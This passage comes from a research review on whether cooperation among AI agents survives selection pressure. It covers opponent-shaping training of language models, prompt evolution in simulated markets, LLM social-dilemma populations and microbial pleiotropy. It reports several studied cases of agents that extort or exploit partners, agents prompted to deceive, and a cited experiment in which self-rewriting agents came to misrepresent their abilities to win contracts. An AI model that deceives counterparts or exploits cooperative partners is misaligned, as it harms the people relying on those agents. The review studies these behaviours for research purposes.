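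If an agent helps in the donation game, its own advantage is about −1 and its partner's is about 3, ignoring effects on later rounds. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma, the credit for helping is −1 + 1.35P. If things have gone well and P is 2, the credit is 1.7, so training makes helping more likely. If things have gone badly and P is −2, the credit is −3.7, so training discourages helping more than own-payoff training would.

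The rule in effect gives the agent a coupling strength λ of βγP, which is positive towards partners that have treated it well and negative towards those that haven't, whereas a fixed λ is the same for all partners. In Dridi and Akçay's model, selection could favour a similarly conditional weight.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA and, under some restrictions, LOLA both contain a product of advantages of this kind. They also prove that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Always defecting and tit-for-tat are both equilibria of the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the rule helps learners reach tit-for-tat but can't move a pair that has already settled into always defecting.

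The product of two negative numbers is also positive, and Piche and colleagues found that when they set β too high, agents could increase the extra term by doing badly themselves. For each game, the researchers chose the smallest β that reliably kept training away from greedy play.

### How the retrained models played

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with this rule in eight runs per game. A model played its current self half of the time and a stored earlier version the other half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents scored close to 3 points with each other and with partners that always cooperate. Against constant defectors, they lost the first round and then defected. The scores per round in the other games were as follows.

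| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust and Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment / cooperator | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment / greedy player | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |

These averages include both successful and failed runs. In Trust and Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 points, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. The failed runs may also explain most of the apparent exploitation of cooperators in that game. In Split No-Comm, the failed runs explain only part of it, so the successful agents there probably took advantage of partners that never retaliate.

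The most demanding test resembled the one GPT-OSS-120B had failed. The researchers froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new model against them, rewarding it only for its own points. In eight runs, the new model found no way to exploit the agents and learned to cooperate. Training a model on its own payoff can therefore produce cooperation when its partner already reciprocates.

In some games, the rule didn't work by itself. Without the store of earlier versions, Split No-Comm scores fell to the greedy level, and in Trust and Split the rule worked only with the comparison between games with the same random set-up. Every run turned greedy when β was set to zero, even with both of these in place. The method also failed to transfer to another model, Olmo3 7B, whose outputs became malformed in all three runs, although the researchers hadn't tuned the settings for it. Simply telling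 a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce reliable cooperation in the two splitting games.

Duque and colleagues had earlier used the rule with small networks in a seven-player game much like Harvest. In the tests, five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit scores 1, the best of ten Advantage Alignment runs scored 1.63, and every other method averaged below 1.

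### Would a self-interested developer keep the rule?

The update includes the partner's advantage, so training rewards helping a partner that has behaved well. Cooperation that lasts under this rule is therefore no evidence against the sceptic, who is concerned about what happens when somebody can replace the rule. A developer could replace it just by setting β to zero.

Suppose a developer's agent meets partners at random, some trained with Advantage Alignment and the rest greedy. Based on the averages above, an Advantage Alignment agent in Split No-Comm scores half a point less per round than a greedy agent when the partner is greedy, but 23.3 points more when the partner uses Advantage Alignment. It therefore scores higher on average once about 2% of partners use Advantage Alignment. In Trust and Split the threshold is about 10%. Both are well below the 27% that André and Nolfi's reciprocating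 robots needed. The developer doesn't need access to other firms' agents, since the rule uses the partner's advantages only during training, and the developer can train the agent against itself.

The first developer to adopt the rule in an entirely greedy market would still lose slightly. Developers would have most reason to drop the rule if most partners cooperated unconditionally, because greed would then score higher, at 141.7 points against 134.0 in Split No-Comm.

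A rival could also adopt a more sophisticated learning rule. Foerster and colleagues tested this by treating the choice of rule as a game. Against a LOLA agent, a naive learner scored −1.54 and another LOLA agent scored −1.04. A rule that anticipates LOLA's own learning step scored −1.17, worse than LOLA's score. The researchers concluded that both players using LOLA might be stable among rules that follow local gradients, but warned that a global search might find ways to exploit LOLA.

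*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that treats a whole repeated game as one move in a larger game, in which the partner learns between moves. M-FOS learns to maximise its total payoff over 100 learning steps, rather than anticipating a single one. The table shows what each learning rule on the left earned per round against each partner.

| Learning rule | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
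|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.98 | −1.52 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.09 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −0.73 | −1.01 |

M-FOS does best in every column, so a self-interested developer would drop LOLA for it. Against a naive learner, it plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then switches between taking an unfair share and defecting outright. But when both developers use M-FOS, each gets −1.01, almost the same as full cooperation, so competition within this set of rules removes LOLA but not cooperation.

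M-FOS exploited LOLA only when Lu and colleagues trained it by evolutionary search. The version trained by gradients drew with LOLA, at −1.03 to −1.02. Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate under a special training schedule, which started them against naive learners and gradually introduced them to each other. Lu and colleagues used this schedule because learning from scratch against each other is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point.

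Opponent-shaping rules don't favour cooperation as such. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Going straight wins a point if the other swerves, and if neither swerves both lose 100. LOLA earned 0.94 against a naive learner by going straight and forcing it to swerve. Two LOLA agents both went straight and averaged −85.96. Every developer facing naive rivals would want to use LOLA in this game, but they would all do worse once their rivals used it too.

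### Cooperation through extortion

The choice among these rules may matter less if agents can learn to cooperate from their own payoffs without any such rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, choosing each move from the full history of the game. Each agent learned only from its own reward. It played half of its games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which kind of partner it had. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two training algorithms and across ten seeds.

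The mechanism depends on extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can arrange its responses so that its own gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times its partner's. If the partner cooperates fully, the extortioner gets about 3.73 per round and the partner 1.91. The partner would get only 1 by always defecting, so an agent that adapts to increase its own payoff will learn to cooperate.

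Weis and colleagues tested the steps separately. Agents trained only against the random fixed strategies learned to identify what kind of partner they faced and adjust within a single game. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. They then trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during the game, and the weight updates reinforced this until both mostly cooperated.

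When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told each agent who its partner was, the agents ended in mutual defection. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to adapt during the game, so an extortioner has no adaptation to exploit. The variety of partners therefore served the same purpose as an opponent-shaping rule in other designs.

This arrangement fits a developer's self-interest better, because an agent that adjusts quickly to any partner is useful anyway. But another agent can extort such an agent once its weights have stopped changing, as happened to the frozen agent.

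Weis and colleagues suggest that the result could carry over to language models, which also adapt within a conversation and train on varied material. They haven't tested this, and Piche and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it. In their runs with β = 0, the model also played against varied partners, drawn from the store of earlier versions, and still turned greedy. The earlier versions may have been too similar, or ten rounds may have been too few for one player to wear down another.

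## Populations of language-model agents under selection

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, so they can't train it on its own payoff, which made Piche and colleagues' models greedy. But they can rewrite its instructions, give it a different strategy or switch to another model, and they tend to copy whatever works for others. Selection can therefore act on a population of agents even when no model's weights change.

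In the experiments so far, a successful agent passes on its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task), a written strategy, or the choice of model. Any mutation changes one of these, so a cooperative tendency in a model's weights can disappear only if a prompt overrides it or users abandon the whole model.

Two standard selection rules recur in these experiments. In replicator dynamics, a type's share of the population grows if its average score is above the population's average and shrinks if it is below. In a Moran process, each step copies one agent, usually a high scorer, and the copy replaces a randomly chosen agent. This repeats until only one type remains.

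### A market that charged for tokens

Pilgrim and colleagues give the clearest demonstration of selection on prompts, though their experiment does not involve cooperation. They simulated markets of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question about five-digit numbers.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer was fined 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but every token the agent wrote (a word or piece of a word) cost 1 unit. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program replaced it with a new agent. The new agent's prompt was copied from one of the five most profitable survivors and reworded, also by Claude. Neither the agents nor the rewording model was given the payment rules, so none of them could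 plan for bankruptcy.

The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

| Version | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens charged for | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No payments (neutral control) | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Charging for tokens cut accuracy to 10%, although nothing in that market penalised accuracy. Accuracy and token use are correlated traits, which change together because they share a cause. Claude gets more of these sums right when it writes out its working, which takes tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. By the end, the surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

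In the neutral control, the program removed two random agents each round and replaced them with reworded copies of other random agents, so any change came from the rewording or chance, not selection. Accuracy rose by 29 points, about half as much as in the market with fines. This rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewords them. Final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than in the control, so Pilgrim and colleagues attribute that difference to selection, but they can't attribute the extra tokens to it.

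The market that charged for tokens was probably still changing when the experiment ended. An agent there broke even at 100 tokens per answer, so the average agent, which used 160, was losing 60 units a round. At that rate, a new agent would go bankrupt in its 17th round.

This study measured accuracy, not cooperation, and its agents never interacted. It does suggest that built-in cooperation could also disappear without anyone gaining by exploiting a partner, if cooperation depends on something the market makes expensive. If an agent has to reason about a partner's past behaviour before deciding whether to help, a charge on tokens would select against that reasoning. The effect on helping is hard to predict, since the reasoning models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested differed widely in how much they contributed.

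### Strangers with a visible record

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies selection on cooperation itself, using a version of the donation game. Twelve agents running the same model each start with 10 units and alternate between donor and recipient over 12 rounds. The donor decides how much to give, and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so they can't repay a donation directly, but donors see how the recipient treated earlier partners.

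After the last round, the six richest agents stay and six newcomers replace the others. Each newcomer reads the survivors' strategies and then writes its own. Mutation here is very different from a random change, because the model that writes the new strategy has access to both the rules of the game and the rule that only the richest half will survive.

Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined with GPT-4o, whose agents became less and less trusting. Runs with the same model also differed, depending on the strategies they happened to start with. When Vallinder and Hughes let agents give up some of their own resources to punish one another, only the Claude agents used punishment to raise their scores further.

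Helping a stranger can pay if others see it and reward it later, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. Suppose agents help only those with a good record. Vallinder and Hughes cite the standard result that this strategy resists free-riders when

q × benefit > cost

where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. This is Hamilton's rule with q in place of r. The recipient in their game gets twice what the donor gives up, so q has to exceed one half, and donors were always shown some of the record.

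However, the formula assumes that donors refuse to help agents with a bad record. If donors give to everyone, a stingy agent keeps its money and still receives donations. The strategies that the models wrote therefore determined whether defection was profitable in this game. The Claude agents developed increasingly intricate ways to cut off free-riders, including rules based on how a recipient's own partners had behaved.

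The experiment had no neutral control, so, as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, it can't separate the effect of selection from each model's habits in writing new strategies. Claude might write more cooperative strategies whenever it reads older ones, even if the program picked the survivors at random.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues used agents that share a renewable resource, read how their peers are doing, and adjust their own behaviour without any copying. The models again differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation.

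### The same models with and without repetition

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for the sceptical argument, because it changes the rules of the game while keeping the agents and the selection rule the same. It measured how six models, each told to maximise its own points, scored against one another in four social dilemmas, three with two players and one with three. It then simulated selection among whole models by running 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, without mutation, from equal shares of the six.

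On the scale in the table, 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Terms of play | Average score before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not run |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | Not run |

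A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, and it can make its cooperation depend on everyone delegating. A contract binds players to make payments to each other that depend on their actions. The models themselves proposed and voted on the terms of both.

In single games, only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, still cooperated often. It scored −0.13 on average, less than it would have if everyone had defected, and selection removed it from the population, as the sceptical argument predicts.

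Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation score higher than defection. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3. After each round, the match continues with a probability of 0.8, so it lasts five rounds on average. Against a partner that cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good, an agent that always cooperates can expect to earn 5 × 2 = 10 points, while one that always defects can expect 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. Selection on individual points then favours agents that cooperate.

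Tewolde and colleagues report that selection raised cooperation to between 90% and 100% under their mechanisms other than reputation. They couldn't run selection under reputation because agents keep changing partners, so pairings of models have no fixed scores. Reputation also did poorly before any selection, and giving the models more information made it worse. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet.

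The cooperation that spread under repetition was hardly built in, since all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time they played a game only once. Without repetition, these models would presumably stop cooperating at once, before selection had any effect. Only GPT-4o tended to cooperate without getting anything in return, and it was the model that selection removed.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found a "cooperative bias" under selection in another repeated game. Each of four recent models wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds, in three prompting styles. Each agent inherited one of the three attitudes. For each two-player match, it drew a random strategy from the set for that attitude. Populations of 12 agents evolved by a Moran process based on their payoffs, apparently without mutation, until all had the same attitude.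 Zúñiga Bolívar ran each condition 500 times.

When the population started with four agents of each attitude, aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompting style, compared with the third expected by chance. Cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations. Neutral agents narrowly led in the other two, where they cooperated with non-aggressive partners about as reliably as the cooperative agents did.

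But aggression lowered agents' scores in these matches. With GPT-5.4 Mini's default strategies, two cooperative agents earned 3.00 points each per round. An aggressive agent earned 1.079 against a cooperative partner, who earned 1.074. The 0.005 difference equals the 5 points from one unanswered defection, averaged over 1,000 rounds. After that defection, the partner retaliated. Across all models and prompting styles, aggressive agents earned between 45% and 93% of what cooperative agents earned. Selection favoured the agents with higher scores, so the result is no evidence against the sceptic.

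Cooperation was less secure when the program reversed each move with 10% probability. Aggressive agents then won more often in every combination, probably because partners retaliated against accidental defections. When eight of the twelve agents also started out aggressive, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs.

### Anonymous groups

Retaliation works well between two players because each knows who defected, but players in a large anonymous group can't aim it at anyone. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played in such groups.

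Each assistant had two inherited settings: a model, one of three, and an attitude, Collective or Selfish. Each model had already written a set of programs for each attitude. A user who copied someone else's settings got a new program from the matching set, because users may know which assistant a friend has without knowing exactly what it does.

In each generation, users played four or more games of 20 rounds in random groups. Each then compared points with a randomly chosen user and copied that user's settings with probability

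1 / (1 + e^−(other's points − own points))

Users copied an equally successful peer half the time. Because points were on a scale from 0 to 1, even the largest possible gap raised this only to 73%. Selection was therefore fairly weak, but it continued for 2,000 generations. Each setting had a 0.25% chance of mutating per generation, so neither attitude could disappear permanently.

Willis and colleagues used three games. In the public goods game, the program doubled all contributions and shared them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefited if at least half of the group contributed. In the common pool game, players drew on a resource that regrew if they took less. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the lowest possible group total to 100% for the highest.

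| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Mutation alone would have kept the two attitudes at about 50% each. In groups of 64, selection therefore worked against the Collective attitude in all three games.

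In the public goods game, a player who contributes one coin gets half of it back in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Group size also affects how the other players respond to a defector, because their programs receive only the number of players who cooperated in the previous round. If one player in a group of four stops cooperating, each of the others loses a third of its possible cooperating partners, which may be enough to make its program stop cooperating too. In a group of 64, one defector barely changes the count, so it can keep benefiting from the others' contributions.

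Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because of group selection. If half of the users are Collective, one in sixteen groups of four will consist only of Collective users, while a group of 64 almost never will. All-Collective groups earn a lot, so others copy their members.

I doubt lucky groups are enough by themselves. If every player always contributed or never did, contributors in random groups of four would earn on average half a coin less per round than non-contributors, whatever their share of the population. Lucky groups can make a difference only because the programs respond to one another, so an all-Collective group may keep cooperating when a mixed one would not. Willis and colleagues expected luck to matter less if each user played more games per generation, but found that changing the number of games had little effect on the results.

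The attitude labels are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. In the common pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, split almost equally between Collective and Selfish. Selection mainly favoured the model rather than either attitude, and the model's Selfish programs also produced good results for the group when the group was small.

### Programs that can read each other

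Some economic models predict that cooperation can survive if agents see one another's dispositions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave agents the other player's source code, which is even more revealing.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner paired agents that all ran the model Kimi K2 but were prompted with one of three goals. The first was to maximise their own payoff, the second was to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the third was to use deception where it helped. Each pair met ten times. At each meeting, both agents submitted programs that could read each other's code, and the programs played ten rounds. Before the next meeting, each agent saw its opponent's last program and could rewrite its own. The researchers measured the average payoff for every pairing and applied replicator dynamics to the three goals, without mutation.

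One of the two games was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and pick up coloured coins. A player who takes a coin of the other player's colour gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2. In this game, the plain payoff maximisers took over the population from every starting mix. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The initial shares determined which type won.

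Visible code therefore wasn't enough to protect cooperative agents in the Coin Game. The models could probably understand the code. In a separate test, the best of them correctly predicted in 88% of cases whether a program would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. But after the first meeting, the agents' programs used the opponent's code much less and relied more on the history of play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that relying on history works better in the prisoner's dilemma, where a program needs only a few lines to copy the partner's last move. Reciprocating on the Coin Game's grid takes more complicated code.

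### Which experiments made defection pay

Zúñiga Bolívar notes that the cooperative bias in populations of 12 seems to conflict with Willis and colleagues' results. Population size and the selection rule, which Zúñiga Bolívar raises as possible explanations, don't seem to be the main reason. Willis and colleagues had 512 users and the same copying rule throughout, yet welfare in the public goods game fell from 65% to 4% when they changed only the group size. Tewolde and colleagues, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, also got opposite results with one selection rule when they changed the game.

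The results fit together better if one asks whether an agent could earn more by defecting, once the other agents had responded.

| Setting | Players per game | Mutation | Did defecting pay? | Cooperation under selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, visible records | 2 | Newly written strategies | Depended on the others' strategies | Rose or fell, depending on the model |
| Single games | 2–3 | None | Yes | Nearly disappeared |
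| Repetition, mediator or contracts | 2–3 | None | Not against partners that respond | Rose to nearly 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 1,000 rounds | 2 | None described | No, on average | Usually won |
| Anonymous groups of 4 | 4 | 0.25% per setting | Probably less than in large groups | Partly survived |
| Anonymous groups of 64 | 64 | 0.25% per setting | Yes | Mostly disappeared |
| Coin Game, visible code | 2 | None | Yes | Lost to payoff maximisers |

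The single games, the groups of 64 and the Coin Game most clearly rewarded defection, and selection worked against cooperation in all three. The sceptical argument holds up well in these cases, but the cooperation was easy to replace because it came from a few words in a prompt or from the choice of model. A user could change either in one step without changing how the game worked. An agent whose other abilities depended on the same structure as its cooperation would be a harder test of that argument.

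Most of the experiments where cooperation did well have a different weakness, the lack of mutation. Vallinder and Hughes describe how a cooperative population can decay unnoticed at first. Without free-riders, agents that help everyone earn as much as agents that help only those with a good record, so unconditional helpers can become common by chance. A free-rider that appears later can then exploit them. A Moran process that stops when everyone is cooperative can't show this. Willis and colleagues included continual mutation, about two or three changes per generation across the population, but it only switched users among six existing combinations of model and attitude.

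None of these studies let a rival search for the best way to exploit an established cooperative population. Piche and colleagues did this by training a new model against frozen agents. Agents that revise their own prompts might be able to search this way without retraining. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ying and others in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

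## Microbes that tie cooperation to a trait they need

A user can change an agent's prompt from Collective to Selfish without losing any of the agent's other abilities. In some microbes, by contrast, the gene or signal that causes cooperation also controls something the cell needs for itself. Nothing rewards the cell for cooperating, but a mutation that stops the cooperation also damages the cell. This is a case of pleiotropy, in which one gene or regulatory link affects two or more traits, and it is the closest biological counterpart of built-in cooperation.

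In the sceptical argument, linking cooperation to a trait the microbe needs is one thing that could make up for what it loses by cooperating. This works only while the two traits stay linked, and biologists disagree about when they do.

### Stalk cells and shared enzymes

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as separate amoebae that sometimes gather into a group. About 20% of the cells then die to form a stalk, which holds up the rest as spores so they can disperse. A cell that avoids the stalk while others build it should leave more offspring.

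Foster, Shaulsky and colleagues (2004), in *Pleiotropy as a mechanism to stabilize cooperation*, identified a gene, dimA, that cells need to respond to the chemical signal for becoming stalk. Mutants without a working dimA don't respond, so they avoid becoming stalk, as a cheat would. But when the researchers mixed them with normal cells, the mutants also failed to get into the spores, and they lost more by this than they gained by avoiding the stalk.

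The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* ties cooperation to a trait it needs more loosely. Its cells release signal molecules, and when these build up in a dense population, the cells switch on dozens of genes, a process called quorum sensing. Many of these genes produce public goods, which cells release and any neighbour can use (Feng, Kostylev and colleagues, 2019, *Dynamics of cheater invasion in a cooperating population of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*). One is protease, an enzyme that breaks down protein outside the cell into pieces small enough to absorb. Quorum sensing also switches on a few private enzymes that stay inside the cell, such as Nuh, which helps it digest a nutrient called adenosine.

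A mutant that doesn't respond to the signals saves the energy of making protease and can live on the protein its neighbours digest. According to *Seeding Public Goods Is Essential for Maintaining Cooperation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, such cheats spread readily when protein is the only food and often level off alongside the producers, but the population collapses if there are too many of them. In *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms*, Popat, Crusz and colleagues (2012) found that cheats also made biofilms (the dense layers that bacteria form on surfaces) thinner and slower to grow.

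If the food includes adenosine, the same mutant is at a disadvantage because it has lost Nuh along with the protease. In 2012, Dandekar and colleagues called this "a metabolic incentive to cooperate" and showed that it can keep cheats from invading.

### When mutation can break the link

Results like these suggested that pleiotropy could protect cooperation even among unrelated cells. To test the idea, dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018), in *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, modelled cells that secrete a public good. A cell gives up c to make a product worth b, which all N cells in its group share equally, including the cell that made it. Hamilton's rule then says that selection favours cooperation when

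r(N − 1)b/N + b/N > c

The first term is the benefit to the rest of the group, weighted by relatedness, and the second is the part of the benefit that the cell gets back. Now suppose that a cell which stops cooperating also loses a private trait worth d. The condition becomes

r(N − 1)b/N + b/N + d > c

In groups of ten with b = 1 and c = 0.6, cooperation requires a relatedness of more than 0.56 if it isn't linked to a private trait. Linking it to a private trait worth 0.4 lowers that threshold to 0.11. If a cell can't reproduce without the private trait, cooperation beats non-cooperation at every level of relatedness.

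However, d doesn't depend on what the linked trait does. In groups of ten with r = 0.5, the net effect of a trait is 0.55b − c without the link and 0.55b − c + d with it. The examples below use d = 0.4.

| Linked trait | Benefit to the group, b | Cost, c | Net effect without the link | Net effect with the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.13 | 0.28 |
| Useless | 0 | 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
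| Harmful to everyone | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.27 | 0.14 |

The link would make selection keep all three traits, which it would otherwise remove. The harmful trait might be releasing an antibiotic to which neither the cell nor its neighbours are resistant. dos Santos and colleagues compare this to an earlier finding that punishment can sustain cooperation, or anything else, among people. An engineer who tied an agent's helping to a capability it needs would face the same risk, since the tie would preserve a badly designed form of helping just as well as a good one.

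dos Santos and colleagues then ran simulations in which the link itself, fixed until now, could change. Each of 100 patches started with ten cells, and the researchers set the relatedness of these cells at values from about 0 to 1. The cells multiplied for ten generations, with c = 0.1, then dispersed and mixed, and a new set of founders colonised the patches. Each new cell mutated with probability 0.001. The private trait was essential, which gave the link its best chance of working. Each simulation ran for 100,000 generations.

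When every mutation that stopped cooperation also removed the private trait, linked cooperators always won. When mutation could break the link, cooperation survived only where Hamilton's rule already favoured it, exactly as in simulations with no link. At b = 0.5, that means a relatedness above about 0.11, and at b = 0.2, above about 0.44. (The simulated thresholds were slightly lower, because relatedness within a patch rises as the cells multiply.)

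Cheats arose in two steps. The first mutation separated the control of cooperation from that of the essential private trait, leaving a cell that still had both. This cell behaved just like its linked neighbours, so selection did almost nothing to remove it. A second mutation then switched off cooperation but left the private trait intact. The resulting cheat used the public good without making any, so at low relatedness its descendants took over.

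The first step is a plateau like the one in the donation game, and populations in these simulations had many chances to cross it by accident. At b = 0.2, a population of cooperators goes through about 290,000 births, and so about 290 mutations, between one dispersal and the next. There were 10,000 such rounds.

The result held when mutations were 10 or 100 times more likely to destroy a function than to create one, and when no mutation could undo an existing link. The main simulations included unlinked cells from the start, and a permanent link in one lineage does not stop cheats from another. Frozen or shielded agents have the same weakness when they compete with agents that never had the constraint.

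Many artificial designs lack even a breakable link between cooperation and a trait the agent needs. In Yoshida and Man's homeostatic agents, λ is a separate number, and an agent could meet its own needs with λ at zero. An optimizer that scored agents on their own energy would therefore need only the second step. A design closer to the slime mould's would use the same weights to respond to the agent's own need and its partner's, so that damaging one response damaged the other. An agent could still escape this link by developing a second set of weights for its own need alone, and a large network usually has spare capacity for that.

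dos Santos and colleagues did find one benefit of the link, which led them to reverse the usual explanation. Even where relatedness is high enough to favour cooperation, mutation keeps producing cheats, which multiply inside a patch before they eventually die out. A patch of linked cooperators produces fewer viable cheats, because each one takes two mutations, so the patch grows faster and exports more cells. Linked cooperators therefore became more common than unlinked ones where both b and relatedness were high. On this account, cooperation favours pleiotropy rather than the other way round. The advantage was weak, however, and linked cells never replaced unlinked ones completely.

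### Groups that live long enough for cheats to take over

In the earlier model, groups of cells lasted only ten generations. Bentley, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups*, argue that this was too short for cheats to do serious harm, so linking cooperation to a trait the cells need had too little harm to prevent.

In their model, each group starts from a single cell and grows to 200 cells, then stays at about that size while its cells die and divide about once a day. Each cell has a cooperative trait, a private trait and a link between them, each of which can be on or off. At each division, mutation switches a given trait off with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the reverse change is 100 times rarer. The strength of the link is the probability that a mutation that removes one trait also removes the other.

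At the paper's default settings, a cheat divides 20 times as fast as a cooperator in the same group. A cell that has lost both traits gains nothing, because its faster division and higher death rate cancel out. Bentley and colleagues simulated 10,000 groups of each type and averaged the results.

| Strength of the link | When cheats reach 25% of the group, on average |
|---|---|
| No effect | About day 25 |
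| Half | About day 40 |
| Full | Not within 50 days |

These times follow closely from the mutation rate. A full-sized group has about 200 divisions a day, so a mutation that removes cooperation occurs about once every 50 days. At half strength, only half of these mutations produce a cheat, so one appears about every 100 days. Cheats multiply so fast that a group is lost soon after the first one appears. An average of 25% therefore probably means that cheats have overrun about a quarter of the groups, rather than that a typical group is a quarter cheats.

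The two-step escape is possible in this model too, since a mutation can switch the link off, but it takes too long. By a rough calculation, a full-sized group has a 63% chance of producing a cheat within 50 days if the link has no effect, and about a 0.25% chance if the link works at full strength.

That part of the model assumes that the link exists. To find out whether it would evolve, Bentley and colleagues let groups compete. They defined a group's function as its average level of cooperation multiplied by its average level of the private trait. Groups with poor function were more likely to die out, while the others founded new groups. The researchers started with a population in which most cells had none of the three traits.

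Over a wide range of conditions, the link evolved almost as soon as cooperation did, and cooperation then reached a higher level than when the link had no effect. In some conditions, the link raised cooperation from negligible to common. The link became important once a group went through about 5,000 to 10,000 cell divisions in its lifetime, which takes a group of 200 cells 25 to 50 days. Halving the mutation rate roughly doubled the number of divisions needed. For comparison, a bacterial colony can contain ten billion cells.

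The link also evolved when it slightly reduced the group's function. It did not evolve between two private traits, which suggests that its advantage came from suppressing cheats. (dos Santos and colleagues ran a similar control and got the same result.)

### What divides the two models

| | dos Santos and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cells that start a group | Ten, with relatedness from about 0 to 1 | One, or two in a variant |
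| Life of a group | Ten generations | Varied, with a default of about 20 cell lifetimes |
| Size of a group | Grows without limit | Levels off, at 200 cells by default |
| How groups compete | By the number of cells they export | By surviving and founding new groups |
| Can mutation break the link? | Yes, in the main test | Yes |
| Does the link raise cooperation? | No, or only slightly | Yes, often greatly |

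The length of a group's life matters most. In a group that breaks up after ten generations, the few cheats that arise have little time to spread, so a lineage that links cooperation to a trait it needs does only slightly better than one without the link. In a group that lasts for months, the lineage without the link will probably lose the whole group. Bentley and colleagues tested this by letting groups last longer in the earlier model, and the link increased cooperation. They could not take the test much further because growth in that model is unlimited.

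The papers also address somewhat different questions. dos Santos and colleagues mainly ask whether a link can rescue cooperation where relatedness is too low to support it. Bentley and colleagues start with clonal groups, where relatedness is at its maximum, and ask whether cooperation can survive the cheats that arise within them. The two answers are compatible. A breakable link can keep a group of relatives cooperating for longer than relatedness alone would, though it doesn't replace relatedness.

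Neither model finds that a breakable link protects cooperation when groups are fully mixed. Bentley and colleagues report that neither cooperation nor the link evolves when relatedness is close to 0, because all groups are then alike and only competition within them matters. Consistent with this pattern, Waibel and colleagues' unrelated robots almost stopped sharing, even though sharing was partly tied to foraging.

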